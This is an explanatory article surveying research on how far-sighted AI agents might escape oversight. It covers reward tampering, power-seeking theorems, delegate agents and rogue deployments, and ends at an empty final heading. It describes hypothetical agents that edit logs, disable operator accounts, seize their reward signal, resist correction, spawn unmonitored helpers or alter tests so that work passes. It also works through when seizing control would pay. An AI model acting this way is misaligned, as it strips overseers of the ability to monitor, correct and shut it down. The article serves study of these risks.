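# How planning AI agents could escape human oversight by controlling infrastructure or creating other agents

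## What does it mean for an AI agent to escape human oversight?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. Human oversight is people's practical ability to see what an agent does, correct it and stop it. Some researchers argue that an agent that plans far ahead to maximise a score would have reason to take that ability away. They say it might do so by gaining control of infrastructure, meaning the computing and physical systems that people depend on, or by getting other AI systems to act on its behalf.

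*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argued from a formal model that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would interfere with the process that supplies its score. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, *Science*, 2024) extended the concern to long-term planners in general and proposed barring developers from building the most capable ones.

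### Agents, rewards and policies

Suppose a company has an agent run its servers. Every hour the agent receives observations: customer traffic, error logs, machine temperatures and the price of electricity. It then acts by starting or shutting down machines, moving jobs between them or installing updates. At the end of the hour, a scoring program calculates the agent's reward, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the share of customer requests answered on time and falls with the cost of answering them.

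Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which behaviour that earns a higher reward becomes more likely. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, who is also first author on both works above, describes the basic structure. A program whose outputs are actions receives observations and rewards, learns how its actions and past history lead to future rewards, and selects actions to maximise them. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does next, given what it has observed. Early in training, the server agent's policy may be little better than chance. After many thousands of simulated hours, it may include starting spare machines before the Monday morning rush. No engineer wrote that instruction. The agent learned it because the hours after it started spare machines scored better.

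The reward is a number that one program computes and sends to another, and in this example the scoring program may well run on a server that the agent manages.

An agent built on a language model needs software to run its loop of observing and acting, hold its memory and connect it to tools. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, calls this software the harness. It distinguishes the harness from the agent itself, which is the model plus the method that turns its outputs into actions. The harness is a natural place for people to put logs and limits.

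### How far ahead an agent plans

An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it weighs the results of its actions. In RL, engineers usually set it with a discount factor, a number g between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of a reward for each step of delay. A reward one step away counts g times its face value, a reward two steps away g², and so on. The weights on all rewards, starting with the present one, therefore add up to

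1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

and that sum serves as a rule of thumb for the horizon. With g = 0.99 the agent takes roughly 100 future steps into account, in the example that *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of engine control, uses to explain the rule. For a server agent that acts once an hour, g = 0.9 gives ten hours, g = 0.99 about four days, g = 0.999 six weeks and g = 0.9999 nearly fourteen months. As g approaches 1 the agent becomes "infinitely" farsighted, in the phrase of *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026).

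An agent's planning horizon changes which action is best. Suppose the server agent maximises discounted reward and earns 0.90 an hour, and an hour of maintenance would cut that hour's reward to zero but raise every later hour's to 0.92. The agent would lose 0.90 immediately and gain 0.02 in every later hour. With an hourly discount factor of g, those gains are worth 0.02 × g/(1 − g) now. If g = 0.9, they are worth 0.18, and the agent never does the maintenance. If g = 0.99, they are worth 1.98, and the agent does it immediately, even though the servers and the scoring rule are the same. Long-horizon agents are useful because they accept a loss now for a stream of gains later, and the argument for worrying about them depends on the same calculation.

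Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At g = 0.99, those after the hundredth hour carry about 37 per cent of the total weight. Marcus Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) offers a second measure, the number of steps that carry the first half of the total weight. For g = 0.95 that is 13 or 14 steps, compared with 20 under the rule of thumb, and Hutter writes that such an agent will not plan further than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. The horizon is measured in steps rather than hours, so an agent that acts every minute needs g of about 0.9998 to look ahead the same four days. Long horizons also make training harder, because more actions could have led to a good result by the time it arrives. Engineers can set a fixed limit on the horizon by dividing the agent's work into episodes and counting only the reward within the current one.

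Chen and colleagues use two similar terms for other quantities. "Horizon" is the number of steps a task requires. "Time horizon" measures capability as the length of task, in the time a person would need, that an agent completes at a fixed success rate. An agent can work through a thousand-step task while planning only ten steps ahead.

Because RL is only one way to build a far-sighted planner, Cohen, Kolt and their co-authors use a broader term, the long-term planning agent (LTPA). They define it as any algorithm designed to produce plans and rank them by its estimate of how well each would serve a given goal over a long time. A hand-written scheduler that searches year-long maintenance plans for the cheapest would qualify, so the label alone doesn't imply great skill or danger. Cohen discusses the definition in an interview with the Center for AI Policy, where he says that some LTPAs could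 in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build those reliably. Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) uses the term only for agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than humans, which is closer to the group that the 2024 proposal would restrict.

### What oversight needs

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review by a large group of experts led by Bengio, defines control as the ability to exercise oversight over an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. Oversight, in the broad sense used here, includes all three abilities, and each has practical requirements that are easy to overlook.

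To see what the server agent is doing, the company needs records that the agent cannot alter, and a person or monitoring program that reads them in time to act and understands them well enough to notice problems. To correct the agent, staff need account privileges that it cannot revoke, so that they can change its instructions, narrow its permissions or send it back for training. They also need backups to undo what it has already done. To stop it, they need a command that works on every machine where it runs, so somebody has to know which machines those are. The company also needs to be able to operate without the agent. If nobody there remembers how to run the servers by hand, staff can still shut the agent off, but doing so causes an outage that the managers may not be willing to accept.

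*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats oversight as a control loop that can break at several points. For example, an operator overseeing an agent in a server room might give a bad order despite having an accurate dashboard. The dashboard might also be stale or false. A correct shutdown order might never reach the machines, or it might reach them and the agent might ignore it. Either a severed cable or a subversive agent can cause a stale dashboard or a lost order, so a failure of oversight is not by itself evidence that an agent caused it.

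Even sound human oversight has gaps, because people cannot watch every decision of a fast agent as it happens. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this mathematically. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks the human, while the human either trusts the agent or checks its action. The human can change the action only if the agent has asked. This rule is meant to represent highly autonomous settings, where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible. In such settings, safety depends on the agent's tendency to defer to the human.

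### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human direction. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* divides it into two forms. In passive loss of control, people stop directing the system. They may trust it too much to keep checking its decisions, or the decisions may have become too fast, complex or opaque to check. Competitors who delegate more to AI also put pressure on others to do the same. In active loss of control, the AI system undermines human direction, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down.

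The server company could lose oversight of its agent in either way. In the passive version, the agent performs well for three years, the company lets its operations staff go, and nobody reads the weekly report. In the active version, the agent edits its logs and disables the operators' accounts. Both can also happen together, because a company that has stopped reading the logs will not notice when the agent edits them.

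Active loss of control can in turn be intentional or unintentional, depending on whether a person designed or instructed the system to behave that way. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) focuses on the unintentional kind, which it defines as behavior that humans did not intend, whatever the system itself was aiming at. The argument about far-sighted agents also concerns active, unintentional loss of control.

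Definitions of loss of control differ on how hard it must be to regain control. The 2025 report defines a loss-of-control scenario as one with "no clear path to regaining control", while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The difference matters when recovery is possible but very difficult. Suppose an agent had spread through the controllers of a regional water system, and engineers could remove it only by replacing every controller over two years. The older definition arguably excludes this case because there is a clear path to regaining control, while the newer one includes it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording and covers both the active and the passive form.

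On any of these definitions, escaping oversight is a smaller event than humans losing control. An agent that deletes one log entry escapes one part of oversight, and the company may recover within hours. People can also lose control without an AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption by AI can be enough. For example, if the server agent wrecks the company's network with a botched update, neither the company nor the agent controls the servers.

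### Infrastructure

The first route is control of infrastructure, which can be computing or physical. Computing infrastructure consists of servers, networks and the accounts that govern access to them. The agent runs on it, as do the logs, permissions and shutdown commands that people use to oversee the agent. Physical infrastructure includes power, water and transport. Controlling it would give an agent leverage over people, who cannot go long without these services, and control of the electricity that computers need. The two kinds overlap because computers run much of the physical infrastructure.

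The server agent has had permission to restart machines since its first day, but it would have taken control of them only if it could keep running them its own way against the wishes of the people entitled to overrule it. How close it is to that depends partly on its deployment. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* lists three considerations for deployment: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent has access to, and which actions it has permission to take. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with a cloud-computing account may contain the same model and still differ greatly in what they could do.

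### Delegates

The second way an agent could escape oversight is by using delegate agents, AI systems that act on its behalf. The problems this creates for overseers depend on how the agent acquires the delegate.

| Delegate | In the server example | What people need in order to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | A helper that the harness starts to diagnose a failing disk | Usually just the means to shut down the main agent's harness |
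| Copy | The same model running on a rented machine elsewhere | A complete list of the machines that hold a copy |
| Trained successor | A new model that the agent trains to forecast traffic | Its location, and knowledge of what the training taught it |
| Recruited agent | An electricity supplier's agent that acts on the server agent's request | The cooperation of the supplier |

Most delegation is ordinary. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes delegating tasks to other agents in its definition of an AI agent, and Chen and colleagues count managing sub-agents among the normal functions of a harness. When the server agent starts five helpers to check five disks, none of them has escaped oversight, because the company has permitted the delegation, the helpers' actions appear in the same logs as the agent's, they have no permissions the agent lacks, and they stop when it stops.

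A delegate escapes oversight when people can no longer see, correct or stop it, even if they can still do all of that to the agent it serves. For example, a copy of an agent on a rented machine that the company does not know about keeps running after the company switches the original off. Researchers call a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission a rogue deployment. Oversight can also lapse when the company has approved every step. Suppose it allows its agent to start helpers freely, and the helpers start helpers of their own until no member of staff can say how many there are or what they can reach. That would be passive loss of control, and it would also make it easy for an agent with a reason to hide a delegate to do so among the other helpers.

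## Why would an agent that plans far ahead for reward want to take control?

Cohen and colleagues' 2022 argument starts from the gap between what designers intend a reward to measure and the signal that carries it. An agent cannot learn from ordinary experience which of the two it should maximise. If it runs a test and finds that it should maximise the signal, its best long-term plan may be to take over the signal and keep people away from it. Such an agent "wants" control only in the sense that its planning ranks actions that gain control above the alternatives.

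### Two explanations of the same rewards

In a thought experiment Cohen describes on Hear This Idea, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The designers hope that an agent that maximises this number will improve the world.

To choose good actions, the agent has to predict which ones lead to reward, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. Under the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while under the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. The second is called proximal because what the camera sees is closer to the agent's own computation. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched. Even a million more steps of the same kind would leave the agent exactly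 as uncertain as before, because they would fit both hypotheses equally well.

The server agent's history likewise fits two hypotheses equally well, that it earns reward by answering customers on time and that it earns reward whenever the scoring program sends a high number. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), an earlier paper that Cohen and Hutter co-wrote, draws the same distinction for an agent with a human operator. Reward could be what the operator gives or what the computer has stored, and both can be accurate if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

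The box in Cohen's example is a perfect measure, but its reward, like any reward, still has to reach the agent through some physical process, and the agent may be able to interfere with that process. People often blame reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, on a badly chosen measure. On Hear This Idea, Cohen objects to the related term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful specification would solve the problem.

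### A cheap test with a one-sided result

The agent can test the two hypotheses by making the number on the box differ from the number the camera sees. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent puts a piece of paper marked 0.9 in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, so the distal model is wrong. No experiment can favour the box's number over the signal, because the agent only ever sees rewards that arrive through the signal. The agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that".

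Whether an agent should run the test depends on how much reward it would lose by testing and how long it could use the result. The test isn't worthwhile for an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and counts only its next five rewards. But if an agent finds both hypotheses plausible and will be acting for years, it should give up reward for a few steps to get information that improves every later decision.

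Designers could try to rule out the proximal model during training by occasionally covering the camera themselves and pressing a button that marks the resulting rewards as invalid. Cohen argues on the podcast Hear This Idea that a slightly longer hypothesis would still fit the agent's observations: reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Enough corrections of this kind might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he would like someone to find out whether that is feasible.

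### From the signal to everything around it

A piece of paper marked 1 would give the agent the maximum reward at once. But its operators would notice that the agent had stopped working, take the paper away and shut the agent down. Overwriting the memory cell that stores the reward has the same drawback. An agent that plans far ahead would do better if it also stopped people from intervening. *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"* (Felton, 2022) quotes the research paper as saying that securing reward over many steps "would require removing humanity's capacity to do this, perhaps forcefully".

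The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares an agent that has captured its own reward to a heroin addict, but points out that tampering would not impair the agent's thinking. Instead of becoming inert, as an addict might, the agent would go on planning as well as before to protect its reward.

Cohen and Hutter argue in The Decoder that asteroids and cosmic rays threaten the signal as well as people, and that the agent could always use more energy to guard against them. If it could raise the probability of maximal reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, it would do so. People need some of that energy to grow food, so the two sides would compete for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". This is the most extreme part of the argument, and it holds only if the agent never has a reason to stop adding protection. An agent would need far less power to disable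 its own off switch, but Cohen doubts that a small, visible act of tampering would be a good long-term plan, because people would respond by shutting the agent down.

The paper also describes how an agent with few direct powers could begin to take control. Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity* quotes a passage saying that an agent with only an internet connection could "instantiate countless unnoticed and unmonitored helpers". One helper might buy, steal or build a robot and program it to replace the operator and give the original agent high reward. Another might secretly swap the operator's keyboard for a faulty one that reverses the effect of certain keys, so that the agent could experiment with its reward without anyone noticing. The passage claims that such policies exist, which leaves open how helpers would work in practice. Vice's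 *DeepMind says it had nothing to do with research paper* reported that DeepMind denied any part in the paper, despite the headlines. Hutter held posts at both DeepMind and the Australian National University.

### The six assumptions

Cohen lists six assumptions on Hear This Idea and explains how the argument breaks if one of them is false.

1. **A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.** An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to guess what earns points in each, test its guesses and then exploit the right one. An agent that only repeats habits from training may never consider the camera at all. Cohen accepts that habits could be enough for some narrow tasks.
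2. **The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and takes account of the value of information.** Otherwise it may never run the test. Cohen has designed a "pessimistic" agent that violates this assumption. It judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible model predicts, and hands over to a human mentor when every option looks bad.
3. **The agent does not start with a strong bias towards the distal model.** A chess program probably does. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates a simulated game, so the program would spend no effort on the second.
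4. **Testing is cheap.** For an agent that counts only its next few rewards, even a short experiment uses up much of the time that matters to it. An agent whose only actions are chess moves would also struggle to devise one.
5. **The agent's possible actions include some that would let it gain enough power to secure its reward.** This could fail for an agent sealed in a room with its operator, if the agent counts only the reward it receives before the door opens.
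6. **A sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents at a game that it is possible to win.** Cohen thinks this is clear for an agent much more capable than people. One that is only slightly more capable might lose.

If the first four assumptions hold but either of the last two fails, the agent has a motive to take control but no way to succeed. A change in its access or abilities could then make a harmless agent dangerous, even if what it maximises stays the same. The paper, as quoted by Slashdot, calls almost all of its assumptions "contestable or conceivably avoidable".

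The third assumption is perhaps the hardest to check, because it concerns which explanations an agent finds simple before it has evidence to tell them apart. Cohen says this depends on the agent's surroundings and task. A chess program needs no model of cameras or computers, but an agent that runs servers already needs a detailed one, so the hypothesis that reward is a number in a file adds little complexity.

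A different objection is that reward may never become the agent's goal. Alex Turner, in the post "Reward is not the optimization target", and other critics argue that training uses reward to select among behaviours, so a trained agent might do what scored well without representing reward at all. Cohen replies on Hear This Idea that an agent that has to learn new tasks as it goes must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing, and that it can interfere with that observation. He also doubts that anything could become far better than people at maximising reward without trying to. He thinks part of the dispute is about wording, since he would describe an agent that "just wants to win at chess" as one that is convinced reward comes from winning.

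Humans look like a counterexample, because evolution selected people for leaving descendants and most of them don't consciously aim at that. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can test a behaviour only when somebody actually does it, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. An RL algorithm with a model of the world can train on situations that have never happened. This reply makes the argument more plausible for very heavily optimised agents, but it doesn't establish what any particular training run will produce or whether the argument applies to agents built from language models.

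### How long a horizon makes control worth seizing

A simple calculation shows how the planning horizon enters. Suppose an agent earns r = 0.8 a step if it complies with its operators. Trying to seize control of its reward takes k = 10 steps, during which it earns nothing. With probability p = 0.9 the attempt succeeds and the agent earns 1 a step from then on. If it fails, people shut the agent down and it earns nothing more. Over a horizon of H steps that all count equally, the expected totals are

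comply: rH = 0.8H

seize: p(H − k) = 0.9(H − 10)

Seizing control is better when p(H − k) is greater than rH, which rearranges to

H > pk/(p − r) = 9/0.1 = 90

Over 50 steps, compliance earns 40 and seizing control earns 36 on average. Over 90 steps both earn 72, and over 1,000 steps compliance earns 800 and seizing control earns 891. For an agent that acts once an hour, the 90-step threshold is just under four days. Discounting future rewards gives a similar threshold. Seizing control then earns more if p × g^10 exceeds r, which requires a discount factor g above about 0.988, or a horizon of roughly 85 steps by a rule of thumb.

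If p is 0.8 or lower, seizing control never wins, however long the horizon. The effect of better security therefore grows sharply as p approaches r. Reducing the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.85 raises the threshold from 90 steps to 170, and reducing it to 0.81 raises the threshold to 810. Raising the reward for compliance also helps. If r is 0.9, the original attempt, with p = 0.9, is not worthwhile at any horizon. But an agent that complies because p is 0.7 may look the same as one that would never seize control, and its best plan changes if p rises enough.

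The cut-off also depends on the assumption that failure is final. Suppose that people instead put the agent back to work at a reward of 0.8 a step after a failed attempt. With p = 0.9, seizing control yields more reward than continuing to work if the horizon is longer than about 54 steps. Even a one-in-ten chance of success is worth taking if the horizon exceeds 410 steps, because a failed attempt loses the agent only ten steps of reward.

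### Do most goals favour gaining power?

Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns agents that pursue reward. An older and broader claim is that power is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces this claim mainly to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. They argued that some instrumental goals (things worth pursuing because they help achieve something else) are convergent, meaning they help with a very wide range of final goals. The usual example is staying in operation, since a machine that is switched off cannot fetch coffee or make paperclips. Other candidates include gaining resources and information, becoming more capable, and preventing changes to one's final goals. If the claim is right, the worry also applies to long-term planning agents whose goals don't involve a reward signal.

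Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim for Markov decision processes. These are mathematical models in which an agent moves between states, and its next state depends only on its present state and action. They define a state's power as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there onwards, across many possible reward functions. In symbols, for a discount factor g,

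power(s) = (1 − g)/g × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can expect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which it cannot influence. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle either there or in one neighbouring state has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With n places to settle, all reachable in one step, the figure would be n/(n + 1).

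The theorem compares the options an agent has in two states. If every option in the second state has a counterpart in the first, then the first state gives the agent at least as much power for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. Moving to the state with more options also tends to be the best action. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) states that this second result holds only if the two actions being compared lead into regions that the agent would not otherwise reach.

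"Most" here means that if you shuffle which states receive which rewards in any reward function, at least half of the shuffled versions favour the side with more options. For example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, a single dead end, or stay on and settle permanently in any of three other states. If it maximises its long-run average reward, and the four final states have different rewards, shutdown is best in only a quarter of the shuffles. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that at least three-quarters of reward functions likewise favour avoiding shutdown in a toy environment from Turner and colleagues' paper, up from the earlier guarantee of half. It suggests that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

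The result depends on the agent being far-sighted. In the toy environment, an agent with a discount factor of zero considers only the next state, so if rewards are random, it is as likely to go towards the smaller set of options as the larger one. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, whereas training produces imperfect ones, and Turner and colleagues leave extending it to those policies for future work. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Engineers also do not choose reward functions at random. They could choose one that gives the highest reward for shutdown, and an optimal agent would then shut down.

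### Objections to power-seeking by default

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, and to keep its desires as they are. An early choice that opens up more choices later also has an advantage, because more of the possible plans begin with it. But such a choice tends to leave more to chance, which counts against it. Discussing his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular decision. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that there are convergent instrumental goals but does not think power-seeking is one of them.

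One reply to Gallow is that small biases between individual plans can add up. Suppose an agent has ten complete plans, nine of which begin by acquiring more computers. If its desires are random, either of any two plans may be equally likely to be the better one, yet the best of all ten will begin with acquiring computers nine times out of ten. The example doesn't show how often real situations are like this. Gallow asks critics who dislike his way of spreading probability over desires to say which distribution they would use instead, and the answer affects the size of every bias.

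David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates Bostrom's claim that certain things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal from his claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. The worked example above shows how the first can be true without the second. Control would raise the agent's reward from 0.8 to 1, but the attempt has only a 70 per cent chance of success, so the agent does better by not trying. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes an item on the original list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. That conflicts with the bias Gallow found.

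Tarsney takes a middle position. He objects that the existing theorems assume too much about either the agent's goals or the situations it faces, and he tries to prove something more general using finite decision trees and random goals over the final outcomes. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that this often predicts little, because many options cannot be ranked by power until one knows the agent's goal. Suppose one choice lets an agent bring about outcome A or B, and another lets it bring about C or D. Neither gives more power in general. A choice that makes all four available, however, is at least as good for every goal. This is why Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. His view implies that power-seeking is harder to predict in the situations an agent would meet first, where such power is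 out of reach, than in those where it would do the most damage.

Even if the convergence claim is true, it does not by itself show that advanced agents are catastrophically risky. According to Tarsney, the argument also assumes that developers would struggle to be confident before deployment that training had removed the tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman agent which valued power would endanger humanity. He is unsure how much weight the argument deserves, partly because it is unclear how hard such agents will be to align.

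These objections are weaker against Cohen and colleagues' argument, which does not rely on random goals. Their agent has one particular goal, to keep its reward signal high for a very long time, and power is useful for that because people can interfere with the signal. Thorstad's distinction still applies, however. Even if control would help the agent, the conclusion that it will seek control has to come from the six assumptions, including the one about whether taking control is possible.

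### When tampering becomes an instrumental goal

Whether an agent has a reason to tamper depends partly on how its designers tell it to use reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* using causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, its rewards and everything in between as points joined by arrows from cause to effect. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase the reward it observes. Tampering can be such a goal only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the thing it might tamper with, to its reward, though the agent may lack the goal even when such a path exists.

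The first kind of tampering they study changes the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward. An ordinary RL agent may have an instrumental goal to do this, unless the program already gives the maximum reward everywhere. Their example is a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The initial reward function mistakenly pays for rocks. A visit to the user corrects it, and the agent can also alter the payments itself by stepping on certain tiles. The best policy depends on the design of the agent:

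| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does in the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | The reward it will actually receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Current reward function, allowing for later changes | Future outcomes as today's reward function scores them, knowing that a changed function would change its later actions | Avoids the user, leaves the payments alone and collects rocks |
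| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | The same scores, planning as if its reward function will never change | Neither avoids the user nor alters the payments, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | What the user intends, which it estimates from the user's input | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | The function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that the user would reward diamonds, then collects them |

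The second design gives an agent no reason to falsify its reward, but it does give it a reason to resist correction. An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function has neither motive, provided that the function depends only on the state of the world and does not itself affect the world. These conditions can fail. For instance, if other agents can read its reward function, the agent might gain by changing the function to look more cooperative. The two learning designs still give an agent a reason to seek information about what the user wants, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

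The second kind of tampering corrupts the reward function's input rather than the function itself, as with the paper in front of Cohen's camera. In another version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the camera lens. An agent that shares a camera with the reward function has some reason to keep the view clear, because it needs the information to act, but it loses that reason if the two use separate cameras.

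Everitt and colleagues offer two remedies for input tampering. The first is a reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input and gives reward only if the agent has followed a policy known to do the task. This works in principle, but anyone who knew such a policy could usually program it directly. The second remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that remembers taping a picture to the lens will not believe that the picture is a diamond, so it gets no reward for the trick. The reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent could gain reward by entering internal states that the function misinterprets.

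Combining the designs can remove both kinds of tampering as instrumental goals, however capable the agent becomes, as long as the designs' assumptions hold. Everitt and colleagues expect a weaker guarantee from isolating or encrypting the reward process, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They leave open how to choose a good reward function and how to turn the designs into practical, testable algorithms.

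The learning designs also depend on how the agent interprets what people do. On Hear This Idea, Cohen discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's goal from their behaviour. Such an agent could infer that people were trying to bring about good results, or that they were trying to get human-like actions recorded in its computer. The second interpretation gives it a reason to take over the computer, though Cohen says an agent might find that interpretation implausible from the start. Everitt and colleagues find a similar weakness in direct learning. The designer has to specify how the user's input relates to the user's intentions, and the usual model, which treats people as roughly rational, does not describe input that the agent has tampered with.

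## Does the argument apply to agents built from language models?

Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns an idealised planner. A company that wanted an agent to run its servers today would more likely use a language model in a harness. Such a model learned most of what it knows by predicting text and was later trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that each had an end.

### What training does to a language model

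In the first stage of training, a language model sees a passage of text and predicts what comes next. Cohen says on the podcast Hear This Idea that this could count as very myopic reinforcement learning, in which only the next reward matters.

In the RL stage, the developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug, and a grader, which may be automated tests or another model, scores the attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Usually only the score for the current attempt counts, so training doesn't directly reward the model for giving up reward on one task to gain more on a later one. Chen and colleagues report that researchers also score intermediate steps to make long tasks easier to learn from. This probably gives the model less practice at accepting a loss for a distant gain.

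The model doesn't usually see its reward, either. The score goes to the training algorithm, and after release there may be no score at all. Cohen points out that ChatGPT's users have no way to enter rewards while they use it. Such an agent can't test what determines its reward by putting a piece of paper in front of the camera and watching whether the reward changes.

But training can have a similar effect even if the model never forms a hypothesis about where its reward comes from. Suppose that in one attempt the model fixes a bug, and in another it alters the tests so that the broken program passes. If both attempts get full marks, training strengthens both behaviours. If altering the tests gets full marks more often, training will come to favour it.

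### Turner's objection

Turner doubts that reward becomes a trained agent's goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or do the task, but not both. An agent can receive a lot of reward without being a reward optimiser.

In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens the computations active in the AI at those moments, which mostly concern rubbish. Later the AI learns that the button changes its behaviour. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since training hasn't strengthened any thought of doing so. The AI even has a reason to leave the button alone, because it would put away less rubbish if it came to care about button presses.

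A common answer is that training selects for high reward, so it must produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If agents are rewarded for reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as agents that want reward. Cohen and colleagues begin from the same ambiguity, but their agent runs a test to resolve it. Turner's agent has already acquired a motive by the time it could think of the test, and the result wouldn't change what it seeks.

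Mathematicians have proved that some RL algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner thinks these theorems are irrelevant in practice, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximiser, would kill people and take over its reward, but he doesn't think real training produces anything like AIXI. In 2023 he added a note restricting the post to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the world. Developers commonly train language models with such methods, so his objection applies better to agents built from them than to the planner that Cohen describes.

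### Replies to Turner

In the comments on Turner's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever leads to reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. He expects training to favour reward-seeking over time, unless reward and task completion match perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gives the example of a model whose answers are rated by people, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what they will rate highly. Steve Byrnes replies that a slight advantage may not be enough, because other features of training can favour a policy that earns a little less reward. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often the most rewarded behaviour differs from the intended task during training, and on whether the model discovers those cases.

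Turner's objection is also weaker for language models. The AI in his example learns about rubbish before it learns about the button, whereas a language model has already trained on text about rewards, graders and RL before its own RL begins. Reasoning about the grader can therefore appear in its early attempts, and training can strengthen that reasoning if those attempts score well. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse what this kind of pretraining would change.

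A model could also act like a long-term planner without representing reward. Turner's definition allows for this because it depends only on what the agent chooses. Suppose the server agent has learned to look for the scoring program, keep any administrator account it finds, and work around whatever blocks it. With those habits, it could take the servers away from the staff just as an agent deliberately planning to maximise reward could. The two agents would differ when conditions changed. If staff blocked one route, the planner would search for another, while the agent with only habits might be stuck.

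Control may also be useful to an agent that doesn't care about reward. Turner's post quotes Quintin Pope as saying that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop its values from changing in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope describes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. So even if Turner is right, his argument rules out only reward as a motive and doesn't affect the broader debate about whether most goals favour power.

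### Do models learn to work for the grader?

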